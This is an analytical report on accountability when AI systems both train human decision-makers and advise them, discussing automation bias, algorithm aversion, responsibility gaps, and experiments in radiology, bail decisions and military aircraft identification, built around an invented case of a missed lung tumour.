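# Accountability when AI shapes both the training of human decision-makers and the advice they receive

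## How AI reaches a human decision, and what it means to answer for one

People now use artificial intelligence in many decisions that they still make and sign for. A radiologist reads a scan with a computer's score beside it; a custody officer sees a prediction of whether a suspect will reoffend; insurers, judges and military staff use similar aids. Professions and courts mostly treat the result as the person's own decision because they assume that someone who knows the job can spot a bad output and overrule it. AI can weaken that assumption if it also shaped how the person learned the job. Someone who learned from cases that software picked, labelled or marked may share the mistakes she is supposed to catch. If her decision harms somebody, it is hard to say who should answer for it, because she, the people who taught her and the people who built and bought the software all contributed.

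### Two kinds of influence

A decision support system is software that gives a person a score, alert, ranking or recommendation but leaves the final decision to them. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced one that classified suspects as being at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending; officers still decided what to do with them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives this example and counts such systems as partly automated. By the time anyone looks at the output, the software has already determined which data matter and what to infer from them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution; a decision support system goes no further than recommendation.

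A training system is software that selects, generates, labels or grades the cases from which people learn to make decisions. This report calls fitting an AI system to data "model training". Radiology already has several training systems. *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* describes software that adjusts a trainee's worklist based on what she has already seen, and image generators that produce pictures of rare diseases. Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology AI training and assessment*, describe an AI tutor that comments on a trainee's X-ray report and marks it. They also worry about the effects of software bought for purposes other than teaching. If a triage program sends the abnormal X-rays straight to senior staff, trainees see only the remaining ones, and their idea of a normal scan may shift.

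AI influences a decision through advice when its output changes the decision it accompanies. It influences decisions through training when earlier exposure to AI changes a person's later decisions, including those she makes without AI. Either kind of influence can raise or lower a score, so a change in score doesn't by itself show which one occurred. In one experiment summarised in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, trainees reading brain scans reached the right diagnosis 55% of the time with a program's help and 30% without it. This shows influence through advice, but not what the trainees could later do alone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* that trainees using RADHawk, a program that recommends reference knowledge during reporting, gained 14% in graded accuracy, but they warn that the trainees had the program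 at hand throughout the test. A tester has to take the tool away to find out what someone has learned. One product can have both kinds of influence, since a doctor who reads scans with an AI assistant every day is also being trained by it.

None of this makes it wrong to influence someone's decisions. Teachers are supposed to change how their pupils decide, and a second opinion that could never change a doctor's mind would be worthless. Li and colleagues describe a trial in which twelve residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with diagnostic software scored 52 out of 100 afterwards, those with an expert teacher 54, and those who studied alone 38. A trial this small proves little, but nobody would say the software wronged the residents who learned with it.

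*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, asks organisations to write down criteria that separate legitimate influence from manipulation in their own setting, and to tell users when a system's output is meant to sway them. These demands are sensible for advice but fit training less well, because a wrong label in a teaching case is usually an honest mistake, and the trainee who absorbs it has no sign that anything is wrong. For accountability, whether the influence was manipulative matters less than whether it made the trainee better at the job and whether anyone could have found out.

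Two stock phrases describe where the person stands. A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve or make each decision. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as would happen if a hospital let software clear the plainly normal X-rays under a radiologist's supervision. British rules put the radiologist in the loop: as Agarwal and colleagues note, a trained human reader must verify any report that AI generates. Either phrase leaves open whether the person can judge well. According to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), the operator can keep formal authority while the system shifts her attention, her confidence and her sense of who is responsible. (Meaningful human control, a stricter standard, requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that people who understand their role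 stand behind its actions.)

### A missed cancer

In an invented case, a company sells hospitals a teaching platform for trainees and a reading assistant for the clinic, both for chest X-rays. It built both products on one archive of scans bought from a data supplier. The supplier's staff labelled the scans from the images alone, without checking what later happened to the patients, so they marked many faint shadows behind the collarbone as normal, including some that were early tumours.

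A trainee radiologist learns on an AI platform for three years. It selects her cases, shows her the labels and marks her answers, deducting a point whenever she flags a faint shadow behind a collarbone. Two years after qualifying, at the hospital where she trained, she opens the X-ray of a 58-year-old man with such a shadow behind his left collarbone. The AI reading assistant gives the X-ray a low score for cancer. She looks, agrees, and signs it off as normal. Eleven months later, a CT scan shows a tumour that has spread.

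The radiologist and the AI assistant both read the patient's scan, but they had learned what "normal" looks like from the same labels, so their opinions were far from independent.

| Contributor | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | That nobody had checked the labels against later diagnoses | Check a sample; warn the buyer |
| Developer | How often the assistant misses faint shadows; that both products use the same labels | Test on confirmed cancers; use separate labels for teaching |
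| Teacher | Which cases the platform showed, and which it left out | Add confirmed cancers from the hospital's own files |
| Hospital | That one company supplied both products; the local miss rate, if it looked | Audit the assistant; have scans read without it; buy elsewhere |
| Radiologist | That such software sometimes misses cancers | Look again; ask a colleague; order another scan |

The data supplier knew most about the labels but never saw the patient. The radiologist, who had the last chance to help him, was the least able to discover what was wrong with her own judgment.

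### Answering to a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European governance, Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum to which it answers, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must first inform the forum about its conduct, which often means explaining and justifying it. The forum can then question the actor and finally pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. Some kind of consequence must be possible, however, or the actor is only providing information. He also does not count transparency as accountability, so publishing error rates would not by itself make a developer accountable.

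Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise in a conscientious official. The radiologist may have the virtue in full, but whether the mechanism works depends on the forums she answers to.

The radiologist could face an internal review, a disciplinary tribunal and a civil court. The hospital answers to inspectors and courts, and the developer perhaps to a regulator of medical devices. The data supplier may answer only to its customer, under a contract the patient has never seen. It can be difficult to tell who contributed what, which Bovens calls the "problem of many hands". He describes four ways around it for a forum, which can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member for the conduct of all, or each individual for their own share. He finds the last the most morally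 adequate, and medical tribunals work that way. In this case, though, that approach singles out the radiologist, because only her contribution has a name and date on it.

The first step is also difficult. If the tribunal asks her why she called the scan normal, she can truthfully reply that it looked normal. The fuller explanation is in the platform's record of the cases it showed her and the marks it gave. Unless someone kept that record and the tribunal thinks to request it, the tribunal will judge her on an incomplete explanation.

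### Four senses of "responsible"

People who argue over who was responsible for the missed cancer may mean different things by "responsible". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses of the word.

Duty, or role responsibility, covers the tasks and the moral and legal obligations that come with a position. Porter and colleagues add that a duty should be clear, suited to its context and achievable, and should not conflict with the person's other duties. A radiologist whose worklist allows a minute per scan cannot reasonably have a duty to study every scan as if the assistant did not exist.

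Causal responsibility is how much difference a person's contribution made to the outcome. The everyday "but-for" test is whether the harm would have happened without that contribution, and it misleads here. Suppose the radiologist's schooling alone was enough to make her pass the scan, and that a well-taught colleague who saw the low score would have passed it too. Removing either the bad teaching or the advice alone would not have prevented the miss, so the but-for test counts neither as a cause. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test instead, on which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The low score belongs to one such set (a low score, a faint shadow, a reader who trusts the assistant) and the bad teaching belongs to another, so both were causes. The labels count as a cause on either test, provided that better labels would have corrected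 both the teaching and the advice.

A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if, besides causing it, she could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen what might follow. She deserves blame only if she also fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. Legal liability has its own conditions. Negligence, which Porter and colleagues think is the part of the law most pertinent to AI, requires a duty of care towards the victim, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the duty's scope.

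In the example, the parties bear different kinds of responsibility. The radiologist had a duty and was a cause, but the case for blaming her is weak because she had no way of knowing that her sense of a normal scan came from bad labels. A court might still find her liable, because negligence law compares her with a reasonable radiologist, regardless of who taught her. The hospital might have to pay as her employer even if its managers did nothing wrong; *What's my role?* (2024) points out that a party can bear such vicarious responsibility without any causal contribution of its own. The data supplier was a cause, and a blameworthy one if it knew how limited its checks were, but it may have owed the patient no legal duty. If the teacher never opened the platform's case log, though that was part of his job, he failed in a duty, but his failure made no difference if the log would have shown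 nothing odd. The software was only a cause; Porter and colleagues allow that it can have tasks, but not duties, blame or liability.

### The responsibility gap and a first reply

*The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias, argues that with learning machines there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible. Matthias holds that people can justly answer only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The manual for an ordinary machine passes control from maker to user by setting out what the machine will do. The user then answers for running it, and the maker answers if it departs from the manual. Learning machines upset this division because neither maker nor user can predict a particular output. The machine's behaviour can change during use, some errors are part of how it learns, and nobody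 can read a neural network's rules as they could read a program's. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, so he concludes that they create a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. In a footnote, he dismisses the idea that a human expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He argues that the machine was meant for places without an expert, and that nobody would need it if every machine could have one. This argument is weaker now that hospitals use software and experts side by side. Yet his worry still applies to the missed X-ray, in a form he did not consider, because the expert who was there had learned part of her expertise from the machine's labels.

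Philosophers disagree about the gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) places "fatalists", who think nothing can close it, at one end, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb the uncertainty, at the other. The most practical reply is that people and organisations remain answerable for choosing and running the system, so nobody needs to hold the system itself to account, just as nobody holds an autopilot to account. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that organisations decide whether to deploy a system, how much authority it gets, what evidence to keep and which risks to accept. Matthias partly recognised this when he granted that a maker of self-adjusting lifts might be responsible for selling them without proper warnings, but he called that a different point.

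This is close to the main point in the case of the missed cancer. Although no one could have predicted the assistant's score for that man's X-ray, anyone could have predicted that it would miss some tumours. A few hundred scans with known outcomes would have shown roughly how many, particularly if the developer had frozen the model before selling it. The hospital chose to buy its teaching and its advice from one source, and the developer chose to build both on unchecked labels. These were ordinary decisions, made by people who could have asked questions first. The reply does not settle how much responsibility for this miss belongs to the hospital, the developer or the radiologist.

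*Accountability Asymmetry* finds the reply only partly right, because liability after the event comes too late. It argues that an organisation has to build accountability into the deployment before the system acts, though a system that can only read may need little of this. The reading assistant is such a system, but it seems to need more than the paper suggests. Before the assistant read its first X-ray, someone at the hospital needed to decide who would keep the case log, who would count the assistant's misses, and who could switch it off.

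## How a recommendation changes the decision it is meant to support

A decision support system's output may change where a person looks, what she expects to find and how sure she feels before she accepts or overrules it. Researchers first described this problem in aviation and have since studied it in experiments with doctors, officer cadets and judges. Advice improved people's decisions in some of these experiments and made them worse in others. The effect depended largely on whether the advice was right, and the people receiving it often could not tell.

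### From the screen to the signature

A low cancer score appeared beside the X-ray when the radiologist missed the tumour behind the collarbone. That score could have influenced her at several points before she signed the report.

It could have affected where she looked. Many reading assistants mark suspicious areas, and a reader who goes to the marks first may give less attention to the rest of the image. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers. Their gaze patterns changed only when the software's prompts were wrong.

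The score also gave her a starting estimate. People tend to begin from the first figure they see and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. If she had studied the image before seeing the score, she would have had her own opinion to compare with it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view.

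After that, agreeing with the software was the default. She only had to sign to agree, but to disagree she would have had to find a reason, write it down and perhaps order another scan. This difference in effort plausibly makes agreement more likely, but its effect is hard to isolate, and none of the experiments described below separates it from the effect of the advice itself.

Agreement with a machine also makes people more confident. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, asked people how sure they were of their answers to a set of puzzles. Those who could consult a chatbot reported 77% confidence, compared with 65% for those working alone, although the researchers had made the chatbot wrong about half the time. People who received more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

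Finally, fear of liability may discourage doctors from disagreeing with a recommendation. Sánchez points out that a doctor who follows wrong advice may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and one who rejects right advice may be liable for disregarding available information. Although these risks look similar on paper, a doctor who wrongly overrode the software has a record against her that a colleague who went along with it does not. This very likely has some effect on borderline cases, and the experiments probably understate it because they had no patients who could sue.

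### Wrong alarms, missing alarms and rejected advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong output (an error of commission) or to miss what the machine fails to flag (an error of omission). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses these standard terms.

An error of commission starts when software displays false information. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of software that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart drugs and blood thinners.

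An error of omission occurs when the software fails to flag a problem and the person using it misses the problem too. The eye-tracking experiment included cancers that the software had failed to mark. The ten readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers without the software and 39% with it. The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI mistakes, so the drop may be a different size in a clinic. Still, it is the closest evidence there is to the invented case, in which the radiologist passed a shadow that the assistant had not flagged.

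Errors of omission are also harder to investigate because a reviewer has no obvious place to start, whereas a false alarm leaves a record that somebody can dispute. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals installed before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Doctors had not noticed, because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

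Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Disagreement alone does not prove aversion, because the human in the loop is supposed to ignore poor advice. To measure aversion, a researcher has to know how good the advice was.

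### What wrong advice does

Shaw and Nave used puzzles in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind at once. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think it costs 10. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

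People working alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 15, though the percentages in the paper give a loss of about 14. People opened the chatbot on only about half the puzzles. When they did, they took its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time, so they could tell the difference only a little.

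Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The term is broader than automation bias because it includes copying a right answer without checking it. The 80% figure probably exaggerates the chatbot's influence, since many people would have given the same tempting wrong answer without help. The 14-point loss is a better measure of the damage. Diagnosis is also very different from solving a logic puzzle, so the findings may not apply to it.

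Professionals do not seem to be immune, however. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly. The result is alarming, but no hospital would knowingly run software that was wrong on 12 mammograms in 40, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers.

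Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained in using AI would still be misled by errors in AI recommendations (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on how language models work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

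The physicians with clean recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases for the first group and 76.1% for the second. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice, so the gap on the flawed cases was presumably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, although this was optional.

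This trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, as Sánchez notes, so it cannot show that teaching doctors about AI does not work, although people sometimes read it that way. It also had no physicians working without AI, so part of the gap may come from the loss of good advice in three cases rather than from bad advice misleading doctors. An earlier experiment, summarised in the trade publication McKnight's Senior Living, did measure clinicians unaided. They were right 73.0% of the time alone, 2.9 percentage points more often with an ordinary AI model, and 11.3 points less often with one that the researchers had systematically biased. The drop below unaided accuracy makes it hard to attribute all of Qazi and colleagues' result to the loss of good advice.

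### Cadets and civilians

The military also has reason to worry, because it uses decision support systems to choose targets faster. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds per picture to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds the cadet then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The instructions described the source as either extensively tested or still being tested. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had been to university and had done the same task in a 2022 survey in nine countries.

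The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the answer, they switched to the AI's wrong answer about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. Kahn and colleagues also report 3.9% and 9.0%, but those are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions called the source extensively tested, while this description made almost no difference to the public.

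Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the gap, but accept that they cannot prove it. A simpler possibility is that the public had more reason to take advice, because in the practice rounds they identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77%. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill. The surveys were also three years apart, during which chatbots became commonplace, and no adjustment can remove that difference.

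The experiment provides weaker evidence about algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and they conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But they counted everyone who did not switch after correct advice as having rejected it. The number of rounds in their totals matches the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so the count appears to include people who had no reason to switch because their first answer already agreed with the AI.

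### A judge with and without a score

The best evidence from real decisions comes from a field experiment on bail that Kosuke Imai and other researchers ran in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a statistical tool, uses age and criminal history to predict whether the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns these predictions into a recommendation. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases.

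| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge released on a signature, tool recommended cash | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge required cash, tool recommended a signature | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All cases in which the judge required cash | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The tool influenced the judge's decisions, which matched its recommendations more often by 5.6 points. The judge required cash about as often as before, but not always from the same people. To test whether these decisions were better, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted it as an error to demand cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble, or to release someone on a signature who then got into trouble. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the error rate.

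The tool on its own would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash from people who did not need that condition, particularly non-white people. The judge departed from the tool in a quarter of cases, so this was not clearly a sign of algorithm aversion. The judge also did not become better at choosing when to depart from it.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed studies of risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole, and similarly found at most modest effects on decisions. In one laboratory study, participants changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance, which casts doubt on the assumption that people simply approve the score they are given.

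This conclusion is convincing for the tools reviewed, which are mostly old statistical formulas that produce a number or a category. It may not extend to a language model that produces fluent arguments for its answer. Low average influence can also hide strong influence in the few cases where the judge is unsure. And a judge who departs from a tool's advice may be acting on her own prejudice. In Virginia, such departures were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. In another study, some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of details in the case file that the algorithm lacked.

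### Where advice helps

Hospitals could avoid these problems by switching the advice off, but in breast screening they would lose large benefits. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

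In the full results, Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. It detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8%, and raised no more false alarms. The most reassuring result is the rate of cancers that came to light between screening rounds, which include tumours that the readers had missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, enough to show that AI screening was no worse, but not that it was better. The trial did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. It also tested a whole way of organising screening, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from advice to the reader and how much from sending the riskiest mammograms to two readers.

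A colonoscopy trial of 685 patients found similar results. Software that highlights possible growths during the examination raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

Diagnosis from a patient's whole story is harder to improve. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work on up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the rest had only the references. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

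So the physicians gained almost nothing from an adviser that outperformed them. Algorithm aversion or poor questions may explain this, but the trial tested neither explanation. The result is also from late 2023, and the model is now old. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and other work that suggests larger benefits when physicians receive training or the software fits how they work.

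Goh and colleagues' result is an extreme case of a common pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI alone, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that people who are better at a task than the AI can also tell when to ignore it. Dane County is a partial exception, because the judge was better than the tool and still gained nothing from it.

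If the software is the better decision-maker, a person reviewing its advice may reject good recommendations and still accept some bad ones. There can be other reasons to keep her, such as having someone who can explain the decision to the patient, but they don't show that she will catch errors.

### What decides the direction

The accuracy of the AI matters most, and the evidence for this is firm. Suppose right advice raises a person's accuracy by *g* points, wrong advice lowers it by *h* points, and the advice is right in a share *p* of cases. The average effect is then

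*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *h*.

With Shaw and Nave's figures, *g* is 25.2 and *h* is 14.3, so the chatbot would help on average if it were right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, overall accuracy would rise by about 21 points, but people would do 14 points worse on the puzzles it got wrong than they would have alone. A hospital that looks only at the average would be right to buy such a system, even though a patient whose case it got wrong would have good reason to complain.

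The calculation assumes that people trust the machine equally however accurate it has been, which is unlikely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. So as a system improves and makes fewer mistakes, the person using it may catch a smaller share of them.

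Time pressure seems to explain less of people's reliance on wrong AI advice than one might expect. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of their 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). These experiments cannot show whether the same holds for a radiologist at the end of a long list.

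The order of presentation probably matters, as the Columbia researchers found among physicians. It might also help explain why West Point participants, who had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, seldom switched to a wrong one. But that experiment differed from the others in too many ways for a fair comparison, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Ease of checking may explain more than any of these. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, whereas checking a language model's diagnosis means redoing most of the reasoning. Sánchez hypothesizes that this is one reason AI has helped more in screening than in open-ended diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research in which people deferred more to a machine as its output became harder to verify. Cues about reliability may also help. In *Mitigating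 Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians who saw accuracy ratings beside ChatGPT's recommendations scored 7.6 points higher.

Expertise gives some protection against wrong advice. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, though their accuracy still fell by more than a third. *Cognitive reshaping* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong AI output. The evidence is fairly consistent, but it comes mostly from simulated cases. General knowledge of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice among Kahn and colleagues' participants. Knowing the job well enough to form an opinion before seeing the AI's advice seems to help. None of these experiments tested whether that still works for people who learned the job from AI.

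## How AI shapes what decision-makers learn

The radiologist in the hypothetical case spent three years learning from an AI platform before a reading assistant advised her on this patient. Only a few researchers have tested how people decide alone after learning from AI. In some experiments, people kept making the AI's mistakes after it was removed, while in others, people who had learned with AI did better alone than those who had learned without it.

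### Picking up a system's errors

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that a majority of dark cells meant the patient was ill, and the other half learned the reverse. Everyone had to pass a practice round. Some participants then saw a label above each picture, supposedly from an AI system. The labels were correct for 50 of the 60 pictures but wrong for all ten with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

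The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, tested only how the AI's advice influenced people while they had it. On average, students with the AI misjudged 2.2 of those ten pictures, compared with 0.7 for students without it. In the other two experiments, each with about 200 people recruited online, Vicente and Matute also tested people without the AI after they had worked with it. The table shows the share of 40/60 pictures that people misjudged.

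| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI went on making its mistake about four times as often as people who had not. Vicente and Matute also included pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer and which the AI had never classified. In both experiments, people who had worked with the AI were more likely to classify these pictures in the direction of its error. This suggests that they had learned something from the AI and were not just slow to start looking carefully again, which would have produced random guesses.

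In the second experiment, 58% of the AI group said they had noticed the system making mistakes, as did 81% of all participants in the third. Noticing mistakes evidently didn't keep everyone from being misled. Experience of doing the task alone didn't either, since the last group in the table had judged 40 pictures almost perfectly before the AI misled them.

It is hard to say how far this carries over to a hospital. The participants were not doctors, they took the unaided test within minutes, and nobody told them afterwards which answers were right. They also had little to gain from the AI, because they were already good at the task. But they had the correct rule from the start and could have checked every label against it. The radiologist had no such rule, because she learned what "normal" means from the labels.

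Limited evidence suggests that professionals may be susceptible too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues of clinicians who repeatedly saw a model's predictions. Although nobody had intended to teach them, the clinicians' own decisions changed, apparently because they had guessed which criteria the model used and adopted them.

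### Warnings about AI error

If people absorb errors because they trust the system too much, a warning might help. Vicente and Matute tested this with the same tissue task in three further experiments. In each, the AI was again wrong about one kind of picture, and participants did the last 25 pictures without it.

In the first experiment, 175 students received different descriptions of the same AI system. Some read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. While the AI was on, the three groups misjudged 13%, 20% and 29% of the critical pictures, in that order. After it was turned off, they misjudged 7%, 13% and 19%. The students who had read nothing about accuracy followed the AI most, even though they afterwards gave the best estimate of its error rate (22%, when the true figure was 17%). The warning that 20% of recommendations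 were wrong may therefore have worked by making students keep checking, and probably not by telling them something they couldn't find out for themselves.

In the second experiment, a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased roughly halved errors, both while the AI was on and after it was turned off. In the later phase, the error rate was about 14% with the warning and 28% without it. The third experiment repeated this test with 243 people and added a group who never used the AI. This time the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on (32% against 35%). Afterwards, the warned group misjudged 15% of the critical pictures, the unwarned group 24%, and the group without AI 6%.

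Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning reduced the learned bias, because the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI and the warned group did not. That reasoning is weak because the warned and unwarned groups should be compared directly, and the difference between them after the AI was turned off was not statistically significant. The same was true in the first experiment. Still, the warned groups made fewer errors after the AI was turned off in all three experiments, so the effect is probably real, though smaller and less reliable than the second experiment suggests. Warnings had no detectable effect on the ambiguous pictures in the first two experiments.

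A warning is easy to add, and a hospital has no good reason to leave it out. But it can only prompt people to check, and they need something to check against. A notice on the teaching platform saying that some labels may be wrong would not have told the trainee which ones.

### Learning from cases that AI has labelled

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more encouraging result from a large teaching hospital in China, where researchers taught 576 novices to tell malignant from benign lung nodules on CT scans. After an hour's lecture, each novice attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. Some novices saw the cases with an AI system's outline of the nodule, its estimate of the probability of cancer and a list of features such as volume and density. The others saw the same cases without these additions. All the novices then judged 30 new scans, half of them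 malignant, with diagnoses confirmed by surgery or three years of follow-up. The AI classified 25 of the 30 correctly.

In the first of two experiments, He and colleagues randomly decided who had AI in the workshop and who had it during the test:

| | No AI during the test | AI during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 67.8% correct | 75.5% correct |
| Workshop with AI | 71.0% correct | 81.3% correct |

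The left-hand column shows that influence through training was beneficial. Ten annotated cases raised later unaided accuracy by about 3 percentage points. In the second experiment, novices who used the AI for the first 15 scans and then lost it got 87.7% of the remaining scans right, compared with 77.8% for those who never had it. Using the software as a tool taught them more than the annotated workshop did.

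In the right-hand column, the same AI taught the novices and then advised them, as in the case of the missed cancer. Novices who had learned from the AI rejected its wrong advice about as often as those who had not (65.5% versus 66.7% of the time), and they were better at accepting its correct advice. This is reassuring, but the test included only five scans that the AI got wrong, and ten teaching cases give little opportunity to instil a mistake, compared with the thousands that the radiologist in the example saw.

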